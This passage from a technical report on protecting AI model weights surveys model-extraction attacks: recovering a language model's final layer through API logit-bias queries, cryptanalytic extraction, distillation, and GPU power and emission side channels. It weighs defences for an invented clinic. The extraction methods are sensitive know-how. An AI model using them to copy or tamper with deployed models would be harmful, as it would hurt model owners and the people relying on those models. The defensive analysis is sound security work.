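A third category would put a malicious package inside the model's own program together with an intruder in the BMC, although a protected virtual machine should hinder only the intruder. Nvidia already distinguishes these two positions in its guidance on confidential workloads. It treats the infrastructure outside the protected virtual machine as untrusted and releases the keys to the model only after checking the hardware. The category would therefore need to be divided into software outside the protected region and software inside it. On a server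 without such a region, this division does not apply, and all host software with enough privilege has to be trusted.

Recording the whole chain of steps avoids forcing an attack into one category. For the chatbot attack, the record would be "prompt, library bug, memory fault, changed weights", and each step is a possible place to stop the attack. For *FooBaR*, it would be "processor fault, altered training, crafted input", which shows that checking the deployed server's memory comes too late. The order of the steps also matters. Rowhammer leading to control of a driver calls for better memory or a driver with stricter checks, but an attacker who already controls a driver may be able to change weights without a memory fault.

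Describing an attack as a full chain requires understanding every layer, which is the difficulty Intel's asset-centric method was designed to avoid. Two analysts may also divide the same attack into different steps. Chains are hard to count as well, because a company that wants to know how many of its risks involve hardware needs a label for each attack, and a list of forty different chains doesn't provide those labels.

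For that purpose three labels are better than two, provided that the label refers to the component through which the attack first reaches the parameters. Eclypsium's case would then go under host software, since the attacker relies on control of a device's software and not on a fault in the device, though an analyst could reasonably call it a hardware entry. The choice matters less if the record also includes the foothold and whether the attacker was inside or outside any protected region. An operator can then see that Eclypsium's attacker needed a DPU or a BMC, while Stealthium's needed only a package that somebody chose to install.

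## Copying parameters through queries and through side channels

An attacker can copy a model without changing anything on the server. An intruder with enough access can read the weights directly, as the GPUBreach researchers did after taking over a graphics card. Attackers without that access can still learn about the parameters from outside. They can enter through the model, by sending it queries and working backwards from its outputs, or through the hardware, by measuring the power the chip draws and the radio waves it emits while it computes.

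### The final layer of a language model

The spam filter gave away all three parameters in three queries because it is a single neuron that reports its score. The last step of a language model works in much the same way. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The final layer is a table of weights W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it gives every token a score:

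scores = W h

A fixed formula then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this step in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to extract exact information about the weights of commercial language models, which nobody had publicly done before. Their attack works because a vocabulary has far more tokens than h has numbers. In LLaMA 7B, for instance, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens but d is only 4,096, so the 32,000 scores can't all vary independently.

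A model with four tokens and d = 2 is enough to show what follows from this:

| Token | Row of W | Scores for prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Scores for prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores. In every row, the score for prompt 3 is the score for prompt 2 minus the score for prompt 1, so the third prompt adds no new information. More prompts wouldn't either, because any pair of numbers h is some combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of a table is the largest number of columns you can choose so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, so the attacker learns that d is 2.

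The scores also reveal most of W. Take the columns for prompts 1 and 2 as a table with four rows. It equals W multiplied by a two-by-two table G, whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know G, and the scores can't reveal it, because

(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h

A model with every entry of W doubled and every hidden vector halved would give the same answers. So the attacker recovers W only "up to an invertible transformation", meaning that the recovered table is the real one multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix G. In LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million entries and G about 17 million. The structure of the rest of the network could in principle narrow G down further, but Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to do that.

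Real scores contain rounding errors, so no response is ever an exact combination of earlier ones. The researchers therefore looked for the point at which extra responses stopped adding anything substantial. On five of the six open models tested, this gave a value of d within one of the correct figure. On GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, which was arguably the better answer because the model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

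### What a layer cost

Commercial services didn't show customers all the scores. OpenAI's showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose, to steer the output. An attacker could recover the scores by using the two features together, adding a bias large enough to bring any token into the top five and subtracting it afterwards.

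With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five models that were on sale in January 2024:

| Model | Hidden size d | Cost of finding d | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

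OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right. The estimates are for layers the researchers chose not to extract, to keep the weights safe. For ada and babbage, they found the linear transformation G that best aligned their copy with the real layer, and the typical error was then below 0.001. In their tests on open models, random weights gave an error of about 0.02.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The defences they could choose from were imperfect. Preventing customers from setting biases and seeing probabilities in the same request makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the probabilities isn't enough, because an attacker can still adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token and infer the scores from that. The most precise version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, whereas the original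 attack got four scores from one query. Removing the bias option would stop this particular attack, but developers have legitimate uses for it, such as keeping the output to a permitted format.

The method also recovers only the final layer, W. The layers below it apply non-linear functions, so their outputs aren't simple combinations of one another, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. W alone can't generate text, and in LLaMA 7B it would be less than 2% of the parameters. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences. Still, the attack revealed the width of models whose makers had kept it secret. A second group independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time, which suggests it wasn't very hard to find.

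### Extracting whole networks

A separate line of research treats a neural network like a cipher and tries to recover every layer. It mostly targets networks of ReLU neurons. Consider a network with one input x and one such neuron:

score = 2 × max(0, 3x − 6)

The score stays at zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each further unit. An attacker who finds the kink at x = 2 learns that the neuron's bias is −2 times its input weight, and can work out from the slope after it that the input and output weights multiply to 6. They can't tell whether those weights are 3 and 2 or 6 and 1, since 1 × max(0, 6x − 12) is the same function. "Exact" extraction therefore allows for differences like this one, which never affect the model's output. In a large network every neuron contributes kinks, and the attacker has to work out which kink belongs to which neuron.

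This is much harder if the model reports only a label, such as "spam", and no score. In 2025, a team including Carlini and the cryptographer Adi Shamir presented a method for this case and showed that it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), other researchers replied that it sometimes does. Some neurons are almost always switched on, so the attacker rarely sees the kink where they switch. Even one such neuron can block the attack, and observing it switch gets exponentially harder with depth. These researchers propose recovering the missing parameters from their effects on deeper layers instead.

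Extraction also depends on the type of neuron. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends polynomial-time extraction to PReLU neurons, which pass on negative inputs in scaled-down form, provided that the attacker can see scores. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (October 2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues recovered between 51 and 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest test network when the neurons were leaky ReLUs, and none when they were ordinary ReLUs. But their extraction used information that no customer would get, including the target's gradients, hidden values and actual parameters. The result is therefore useful for comparing algorithms but is weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

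*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) reports that polynomial-time attacks for exact extraction still depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on relatively small or simple networks. They therefore don't work on an ordinary image classifier that runs on 16-bit numbers. Carlini and colleagues (2024) listed further obstacles for language models: an attacker can't change a word in the tiny steps used to find a kink with numerical inputs, and the attacks of the time couldn't handle several standard components of these models.

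### Copying the behaviour instead

Many attackers wouldn't need a model's parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually to transfer a large model's abilities to a much smaller one. An attacker can do the same with somebody else's model. The copy may have a different number of layers, so its weights needn't correspond to the original's.

Two models of identical design can make the same decision on every input and still have different parameters. Doubling the spam filter's three parameters gives w₁ = 1, w₂ = −0.5 and b = −0.8. The message that scored 0.6 now scores 1.2, and the filter blocks it either way. Its decisions on all other messages also stay the same, so a customer who sees only "blocked" or "delivered" can't tell which filter they are using. Biswas and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Without access to the target's weights,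 their algorithm got more of the signs wrong, but the finished copy still agreed with the target on most predictions. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that an attacker has recovered the parameters.

Researchers distinguish between an accurate copy, which does a task as well as the original, and a faithful one, which gives the same answer as the original to every input, even when that answer is wrong. Distillation is better suited to making accurate copies. In a survey of attacks on neural network hardware, Potluri and Koushanfar (2024) note that the copy can be biased because the attacker usually lacks the original's training data.

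An accurate copy is probably enough for somebody who wants to sell a competing service, and Carlini and colleagues leave open whether stealing parameters adds much to the threat from distillation. Stolen parameters would help an attacker who plans to flip chosen bits. Simulated attacks such as *TFL*, which made language models give false answers of the attacker's choosing, depended on knowing the stored weights. A distilled copy has different weights, and so different sensitive bits. Even a final layer recovered as W G wouldn't help much, because the bits in memory encode W.

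### Why power use depends on the weights

A processor uses slightly different amounts of power for different numbers. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) studied simple microcontrollers in which the wires that carry data return to 0 before each new value arrives, so power use rises with the number of 1s in the value. In other chips, including GPUs, power use often depends on how many bits change when a new value overwrites an old one. The same electrical activity produces faint radio waves, which an attacker can measure instead.

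One measurement says very little, but the attacker can compare many of them with predictions. Suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight, and the attacker has narrowed the weight down to 3, 5, 6 or 7. The table gives the number of 1s in the binary form of each product, next to some invented power readings:

| Input | If the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 6 | If it is 7 | Power reading |
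|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |

After the first input, the weight could still be 3, 5 or 6. After all four, the readings clearly follow the predictions for 3 and 6 but not those for 5 or 7. Real readings are much noisier than these, so attackers calculate the correlation between each candidate's predictions and the readings over thousands or millions of runs, then pick the candidate with the highest correlation. If the noise is ten times as strong, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many measurements.

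Doubling a binary number only moves its 1s one place to the left, so the candidates 3 and 6 would tie however many inputs the attacker tried. The attacker can tell them apart because a neuron adds each product to a running total. If the total is already 1, an input of 1 takes it to 4 (100 in binary) with a weight of 3, and to 7 (111) with a weight of 6.

This method's great advantage is that it works on one weight at a time, and a computer can easily test all 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit weight. Someone who sees only the model's final answer sees the combined effect of every weight in the network. This is why Potluri and Koushanfar describe hardware attacks as many orders of magnitude more powerful than queries. Their description is fair for the small networks in most of the experiments, but it has proved too optimistic for large ones.

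### From a microcontroller to a GPU

Batina and colleagues recovered a complete network from its emissions, though a tiny one, with three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons. They attacked it first on an 8-bit microcontroller, where about 1,000 measurements per case were enough, and then on a 32-bit ARM chip of a kind common in consumer devices, which took twice as many. They recovered weights to within about 0.01. In one case they got 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89, an error that would ruin an attack on an encryption key but hardly matters in a neural network. The researchers also identified each neuron's type from the time it took to run.

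GPUs are much harder to measure because they do thousands of calculations at once. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from one, using Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. They attacked EfficientNet-B0, a real image classifier design, which they filled with random weights. On the Jetson Nano, they extracted 9,564 16-bit parameters from the first two layers. Collecting the measurements, up to 20 million of them, took ten days, and computing each weight then took about six minutes. At that speed, a million weights would take one machine more than eleven years, although the work is easy to divide among many machines.

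On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, the team recovered 316 8-bit parameters from the first layer with at most 3 million measurements. From the second layer on, that chip combines four weights in each step, so an attacker has to test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. The team lacked the resources to do that or to extract a full model on either board, but thought that a well-funded company or a state could.

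In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made the attack far more efficient by predicting the combined power use of a group of parallel calculations that share a weight, where *BarraCUDA* had modelled only one. They also targeted Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that perform most of the computation in modern AI. On the Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 8-bit weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of measurements per weight as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. When the team combined three sets of calculations, about 10,000 measurements were enough to recover the one weight for which they show results.

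*Kraken* tests an attack on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming graphics card. The team placed an antenna a metre away behind glass and used 2 million measurements to try to identify one weight in each of three tables in the first layer, out of 5,106 candidates. The right value ranked first in one table, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. However, the team assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each target, and they say the attack isn't practical yet. The experiment shows that an antenna can pick up information about weights from a distance, but very little so far, since the team targeted only three of the model's roughly one billion parameters.

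An attacker may not need to copy all of a model's parameters. Many companies take an open model and adjust it with a small adapter, so an attacker who knows which open model was used needs to extract only the adapter.

### Depth and noise

Batina and colleagues and the *BarraCUDA* team both thought an attacker with enough time could probably extract a whole model. Batina and colleagues expected the effort to grow in proportion to the network's size, and the *BarraCUDA* team saw no reason why deeper layers should need more measurements.

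Qaiss and colleagues, who include three members of the *BarraCUDA* team, put this to the test in a simulation. They gave their attacker a perfect instrument that reads the number of changed bits with no noise at all, and counted the measurements needed for a copy as accurate as the original:

| Image classifier | Layers | Weights | Noise-free measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
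| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 200,000 were not enough |

ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, so its size can't explain the difference. The number of measurements grows exponentially with the number of layers. By comparison, finding the key of AES, the standard encryption method, takes fewer than ten measurements with the same perfect instrument.

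Part of the problem is that a classifier discards information. Unlike a good cipher, which keeps scrambling its data, a network gradually reduces thousands of different cat photographs to "cat". Deep in the network, the input to a given weight may be almost the same every time, or always zero, and then an attacker can't tell apart the candidate values for that weight.

Rounding also makes it harder to recover the weights exactly. Near 8, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If a running total is 8 and the next product is either 0.010 or 0.011, the chip stores 8.0078 in both cases, so both candidate weights give the same measurement. This is why even 150,000 noise-free measurements didn't give every weight of the small network exactly. But rounding helps the attacker too, because it removes the effect of many errors in the copy. An imperfect copy made from only 5,000 measurements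 matched the original's accuracy.

Noise makes things much worse. Qaiss and colleagues adjusted their simulated noise until they could reproduce the *BarraCUDA* results, and then dropped the assumptions that had made the attack easier:

| 12.24 million noisy measurements of EfficientNet | First-layer weights exactly right | Second-layer weights exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, attacker told all earlier weights | 85.8% | 76.4% |
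| Trained weights, attacker relies on their own earlier results | 33.9% | 1.7% |

An attacker faces the conditions in the bottom row, where the attack has effectively failed by the second layer. Testing on random weights, with the weights of earlier layers supplied, had made extraction look much closer to feasible than it was.

Side channels might still yield a large model. The simulated noise matches the older experiment, and *Kraken* has since introduced ways to get far more information from each measurement. Qaiss and colleagues also studied only 16-bit floating-point weights, leaving open whether integer weights are easier to recover. Integer weights are common on small devices, and *Kraken* recovered all of them from its target's first layer. Some work still focuses on single weights, such as *Guess My Weight* (October 2026), which is about recovering one 32-bit weight.

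Extracting only some of a model's layers can still be useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had extracted and trained the remaining ones from scratch. The more layers they had, the less training data they needed to match the original model. An attacker could therefore combine the two kinds of copying by extracting the parameters of the early layers and using distillation to train the later ones.

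### Comparing the two routes

| | Queries | Power and emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An account with the service | Usually the device itself, opened up, and knowledge of the model's design |
| Exactness | A final layer up to an unknown G, or small networks almost exactly | Individual weights, often exactly in the first layer and rarely deeper |
| Cost | $4 to $12 for the final layers of ada and babbage | Laboratory equipment, days of measuring, and minutes of computing per weight |
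| Largest real target | One layer of a commercial language model | 9,564 parameters in two layers of an image classifier |
| Main obstacle | Non-linear layers, and answers that reveal little | Noise, rounding and depth |

On this evidence, queries are the more realistic threat to a large model in a data centre, if only because its customers cannot get near the hardware. Side channels matter more for models that run on equipment the attacker can buy, and such models are becoming more common. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, describe developers moving models onto phones, wearables and cars, partly for privacy, because the user's data then stays on the device. This also gives anyone who buys the device physical access to the hardware running the model.

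The owner of such a device can use both routes together. Qaiss and colleagues sometimes recovered all the weights behind one output with the wrong sign, so the copy consistently got that category wrong. A few labelled pictures were enough to spot and correct the mistake. They also describe a 2026 attack by Coqueret and colleagues that relies mainly on queries but uses emissions to see whether individual ReLU neurons are on or off, which is information an attacker lacks when a model reports only labels. This attack enters through both the model and the hardware, so blocking either entry should stop it or at least slow it down.

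Most defences affect either queries or side channels, but not both. Limiting queries works against an attacker who needs a service's answers. Extracting babbage's final layer took up to 40 million queries, which would take about 15 months at one per second, unless the attacker spread them over many accounts. The owner of a camera doesn't need to query a service, because the camera runs its model on every frame. At 30 frames a second, it completes 12.24 million runs in less than five days, and a limit low enough to prevent that would stop it from working as a camera. Rounding or hiding the scores doesn't help either, since the chip has already done the calculation that the side channel exposes.

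According to *Kraken*, a metal enclosure would stop an attacker with an antenna across the room, but not one who can open the enclosure. Shielding does not prevent copying through queries, because the answers leave through the network connection, which the operator has to keep open for the service to work.

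## Choosing defences by entry point

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency. The clinic downloaded the 8-billion-parameter model from a public website, and its staff trained a small adapter on old messages that doctors had sorted. The model and adapter run on a rented server, where the clinic and another customer take turns using one Nvidia RTX A6000. Patients send messages through the clinic's website, and a sorting error could keep someone with chest pain at home.

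The clinic is invented, but researchers have demonstrated attacks through all of these entry points, at least in the laboratory. The capabilities in the table come from Intel's scale:

| Way in | What an attacker could do to the weights | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's training data | Influence the base model | Supplier |
| The downloaded weight file | Make arbitrary changes before the clinic loads it | Supplier signs, clinic checks |
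| The clinic's old messages | Influence the adapter | Clinic |
| Patients' queries | Indirectly inspect the adapter | Clinic |
| GPU memory | Make limited changes, or read and change everything after taking over the page tables | Cloud provider |
| Power use and emissions | Indirectly inspect the weights | Cloud provider |
| The server's operating system, drivers and management controller | Read and change everything | Cloud provider |
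| Packages in the program that runs the model | Read and change everything | Clinic |

The first four rows cover entry through the model, the next two through the hardware, and the last two through host software. Anyone can download the base model, so reading its weights does no harm. The adapter is private, and a copy might reveal something about the patients whose messages it was trained on. So the clinic has to keep the adapter secret and protect both it and the base model from changes.

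### Who has to act

On a rented machine, the clinic probably can't turn on ECC or update the firmware. Nvidia's guidance on confidential workloads gives the platform operator control of the firmware, the GPU's mode and the monitoring, and gives the model provider control of the weights, the serving code and the list of approved software. That division suits a company that sells a model as a service. The clinic's supplier has only published a file, so the clinic has to choose the serving code and approve the software itself.

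The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also divides duties by role. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), developers and system operators both have to keep an inventory of their assets and secure them. Developers have to protect confidential weights, and system operators have to plan how to recover from AI-specific attacks. The clinic probably counts as both, since it trained the adapter and runs the model. A company that only rents out the server is harder to classify, although it may be the only one able to turn on ECC.

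The clinic should therefore ask the provider, in writing, whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, who else uses the card, and who monitors its error counts. It can't assume these protections are on, since GPUBreach found two providers renting out cards with ECC off.

### What each control covers

The next table matches seven controls against the attacks, with a published case for each. A dash means the control does not cover the attack. Most entries are inferences from how the controls work, not test results.

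| Attack | Signed files | ECC | Exclusive GPU | Runtime weight checks | TEE with attestation | Data screening | Query limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training examples (the 250-document attack) | – | – | – | – | – | Sometimes detects | – |
| Edited weight file (PoisonGPT) | Detects | – | – | Sometimes detects | Sometimes detects | – | – |
| Memory faults caused by another customer (GPUHammer) | – | Mostly prevents | Prevents | Mostly detects | Prevents | – | – |
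| Weights edited through a management controller (Eclypsium) | – | – | – | Sometimes detects | Mostly prevents | – | – |
| Malicious package (Stealthium) | – | – | – | Sometimes detects | Sometimes detects | – | – |
| Copying through queries (OpenAI's final layers) | – | – | – | – | – | – | Partly prevents |
| Copying through emissions (*BarraCUDA*) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Several entries hold only under certain conditions. A signature exposes a look-alike model only if the clinic checks the signer's name. Runtime checks compare the model with a stored reference, so they can't detect an edited file if the clinic made the reference from that file. A TEE helps against an edited file or a malicious package only if attestation covers that file or package and the clinic hasn't already approved it by mistake. The entry for memory faults assumes Nvidia's confidential mode, which gives each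 card to a single customer.

Even with exclusive use of the GPU, the clinic may share the server's main memory with other customers' programs, and the weights pass through that memory on their way to the card. Training the adapter on a shared card is especially risky, because the training program could save the effects of a memory fault to the adapter file.

The clinic can screen the old messages it uses to train the adapter, but only the supplier can screen the base model's training data. Clarke and colleagues' experiments showed that checking each batch of messages separately isn't enough, so the clinic should also test the finished adapter.

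The bottom row of the table is empty, so none of the seven controls would stop somebody from measuring the card's emissions. Locked rooms and shielding would help. Another option is masking, which splits each sensitive value into random shares so that no single measurement reveals it. But *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, cites masked designs in which chip area multiplied by running time was about five times as high as without masking. The clinic also can't add masking to a rented card. Given how little *Kraken*'s antenna recovered from a language model, the clinic could reasonably accept this risk and record that decision.

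Tsiatsikas and colleagues found research gaps in much the same way, by sorting 17 papers on attacks against on-device models and 44 on defences. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers did. About half of the defence papers dealt with theft, compared with only a quarter of the attack papers. Because the review covered only on-device models, defences missing from it may exist elsewhere, and an engineer might be able to adapt one.

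Some controls also interfere with each other. Some networks give the same results with different weights, like the neuron whose weights could be either 3 and 2 or 6 and 1. A device could switch between such versions every time it starts, which would make it harder for an attacker to average many power measurements. But each switch would change the stored weights, so a simple checksum would raise an alarm. Oesch and colleagues suggest instead verifying the original model and the code that transforms it, and say that making this work is a research problem.

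### Checking the weights while the model runs

The simplest runtime check for the spam filter is a test email. A message with three links, from someone the recipient has written to twice, should score exactly 0.6. If it scores −2.4, something has changed. A test email without links would be less useful, because the filter would multiply w₁ by zero, so a fault in w₁ wouldn't affect the score.

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, apply the same idea to language models. They run a fixed text through the model and compare the numbers from its last layer with a copy stored when the model was clean. Any difference raises an alarm. To test the method, they flipped 500,000 random single bits, one at a time, in each of ten models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters:

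| Length of the test text | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66% to 97% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The running times assume a check after every prompt. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94%, but with the recommended 200 tokens, five of the ten models fell slightly short. Llama 3.1 8B, the same size as the clinic's model, had a 93.6% detection rate and took 4% longer to run. Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on the model's predictions, so they are less worrying than the percentage suggests. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the check also caught every tested version of *PrisonBreak* and of another attack that weakens safety training.

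*LM-Fix* can also repair a weight without reloading the model. Suppose the spam filter's owner knows that only w₁ is wrong and that the test email should score 0.6. Then

3w₁ − 0.25 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.6

so w₁ must be 0.5. *LM-Fix* finds the rows and columns of a layer that contain errors and solves similar equations for up to 50 weights per layer. The stored data for this takes up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model, and Tahmasivand and colleagues report that a repair is over 100 times faster than reloading.

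They also suggest that operators can check less often than after every prompt, because Rowhammer attacks are slow. *GPUThor* has since shown faster attacks, at least with ECC off. Once a flip has happened, every answer until the next check may be wrong. If the clinic received 60 messages an hour and checked once an hour, up to 60 patients could be affected. Checking each answer before sending it seems better, since it adds only 4% to the running time.

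A check of this kind runs the whole calculation, so unlike a comparison of the weights with the file, it should also detect an altered library like the one in GPUBreach, where the weights were still correct. But an attacker who controls the program could recognise the test text and return the expected numbers. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) make the related criticism in *BitFlipScope* that an adaptive attacker could exploit a single fixed test.

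*BitFlipScope* is meant for finding and repairing damage, including on machines that have no clean copy of the model. A language model consists of a series of blocks, each of which adds its result to a running list of numbers h:

new h = h + α × F(h)

Here F(h) is the block's output, and α is normally 1. The method raises and lowers α for one block at a time and measures the model's errors on exam questions. Raising α for a damaged block increases the errors, and lowering it reduces them. The method then sets that block's α to 0, which switches the block off.

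| Model | Undamaged MMLU score | After one bit flip | After switching off the damaged block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

The method found the right block in all eight single-flip tests, four on each model, and raised no false alarms on a clean 3-billion-parameter model. Karamat and colleagues don't report a running overhead that can be compared with that of *LM-Fix*. A full search took 256 passes through the exam questions, although 64 might be enough, so the search is better suited to use after an alarm than after every prompt. The tests used very damaging flips, and an attack like *TFL*, which changes a few chosen answers, might hardly affect the exam score.

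A model that has lost 10 or 13 percentage points shouldn't be sorting urgent messages. The clinic has the original file, so it should reload it and find out what caused the fault. *BitFlipScope* would be more useful on a remote device that can't download a clean copy.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A TEE could protect the clinic from an intruder in the server's operating system, which signatures and ECC can't do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that, besides isolating memory, a TEE disables debugging features and can produce a signed statement of what code it is running. Producing this statement is called attestation.

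In the clinic's case, staff would first prepare an approved copy of the program, including a checksum of the weights, and encrypt the adapter. When the server started the program, the hardware would measure it and sign the result. A separate key service would compare that measurement with the approved one. If they matched, the service would send the adapter's key to the program, which would decrypt the adapter inside the protected region, and the cloud provider's staff would never receive the key.

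The A6000 has no confidential mode, so the clinic would have to rent a newer card, such as the H100. Attestation would need to cover the GPU as well as the CPU. Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring the CPU doesn't verify an attached accelerator. They add that even a reliable measurement is only a snapshot, so it can't prove that a later calculation used the right model.

Memory encryption gives limited protection against faults because it doesn't stop a weak memory cell from flipping. When the processor decrypts the damaged data, a whole block typically comes out scrambled, so the attacker can no longer choose a weight's new value but may still wreck the model. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a TEE's encryption of data before storing it in memory as protecting the data's integrity as well as its secrecy, but detecting the change requires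 a separate integrity check.

Attackers have also used software to cause faults inside TEEs. Oesch and colleagues cite CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, which misused processors' power-management controls to break Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX, two widely used TEEs. Those results apply to particular chips, but they are a reason to ask which physical attacks a vendor has tested. Nvidia lists side channels and physical attacks among the threats its protection doesn't cover. The provider can still switch the server off, so the clinic needs a way to sort messages without the model.

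On phones and other small devices, a TEE often has too little memory for a whole model, so designers put only some layers inside it and leave the rest exposed. One study cited by Oesch and colleagues found that attackers can exploit the public model from which a private one was made. The clinic's model is also built from a public one, and an attacker can download every part of it except the adapter. If only part of the model fits inside the TEE, that part should therefore be the adapter.

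### Stating the attacker's budget

The clinic might be tempted to tell patients that its model is "secure". Oesch and colleagues argue that a meaningful claim has to state the attacker's budget, meaning the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. They also divide attackers into four profiles by access, which the clinic could use as follows:

| Profile | Access | Example at the clinic |
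|---|---|---|
| A1 | Chooses inputs and sees outputs | A patient using the website |
| A2 | Controls an application, operating system or driver outside the protected region | The other customer on the card, or an intruder in the operating system |
| A3 | Holds the device and can read its storage, measure its power use or attempt limited faults | A technician in the data centre |
| A4 | Can also open the chips and probe them in a laboratory | A specialist who has obtained the card |

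The profiles aren't a strict hierarchy, because some A2 attackers can cause hardware faults with software. They also don't determine the entry point. For example, another customer who uses Rowhammer is an A2 attacker who enters through the hardware, while a technician who swaps the disk is an A3 attacker who enters through the model. The clinic needs to work out who could attempt an attack from the profile and what might block it from the entry point.

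Oesch and colleagues' own table matches eight defences to these profiles and gives a remaining weakness for each:

| Defence | Profiles | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software and updates only | A2 and A3 | The approved version may be malicious |
| TEE isolation | A2 and some A3 | Protection varies between platforms |
| Protected configuration of reprogrammable chips | A2 and A3 | Weights stored elsewhere need separate protection |
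| Masking and hiding power use | Some A3 | Costly, and attackers adapt |
| A different model on each device | After a theft | Devices may share passwords or software flaws |
| Models locked to one device | A1 to A3, depending on the method | An attacker may copy the behaviour through queries |
| Attestation and monitoring | A2 and A3 | Tests can't cover every input |
| Watermarks that identify the owner | After a leak | A thief can still use the model privately |

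The table lists none of the eight as protection against A4, which would require separate physical defences. It also has no row for ECC, even though the paper mentions faults caused by software. The paper covers devices in the field, such as drones and medical sensors, so it leaves out customers sharing a GPU. The clinic can use the profiles but needs its own list of controls.

For query limits, a budget is easy to work out. If the clinic allowed 1,000 queries a day per account, an attack that needed 40 million, like the one on OpenAI's babbage, would take

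40,000,000 / 1,000 = 40,000 days

or about 110 years. With 1,000 accounts, it would take 40 days. So the limit means little unless the clinic also controls who can open an account. The clinic's website shows only how urgent a message is, not the scores behind that answer, which would make this kind of copying much harder still.

The clinic could more honestly say that the base model matches the supplier's signed file, that another customer would probably need days to tamper with it while ECC is on, and that nothing protects it from the provider's administrators. The estimate of days comes from the *GPUThor* experiment on a single A6000. Another card could be weaker, so the clinic shouldn't promise a specific number.

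The clinic can also test each part of the claim. It can change one weight in a copy of the file and see whether the server refuses to load it. It can also use an ordinary program to change a weight in a test server's memory and time how long the runtime check takes to raise an alarm. Neither test would show whether the card's memory is vulnerable to Rowhammer. The clinic needs the provider's cooperation to test for that, because a test on the shared card could crash the other customer's programs.

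Testers should know how the defences work. Oesch and colleagues describe a side-channel defence that runs a model's operations in random order, and later attacks that recovered the order from the device's emissions. At the clinic, a tester who knows the text used in the runtime check should try to fake the result. Staff can also test the model with messages whose correct answers are known. If the supplier has unknowingly signed a model with a backdoor, these tests are the main way to find it, but they can't rule out a trigger that nobody has tried.

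### RAND's security levels and the EU code

AI developers with valuable secret weights have more detailed guidance. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories, such as compromising passwords, bribing staff and breaking into buildings. One category covers methods specific to AI, including model extraction and distillation. The study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, rates each method's feasibility from 1 to 5 for five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies.

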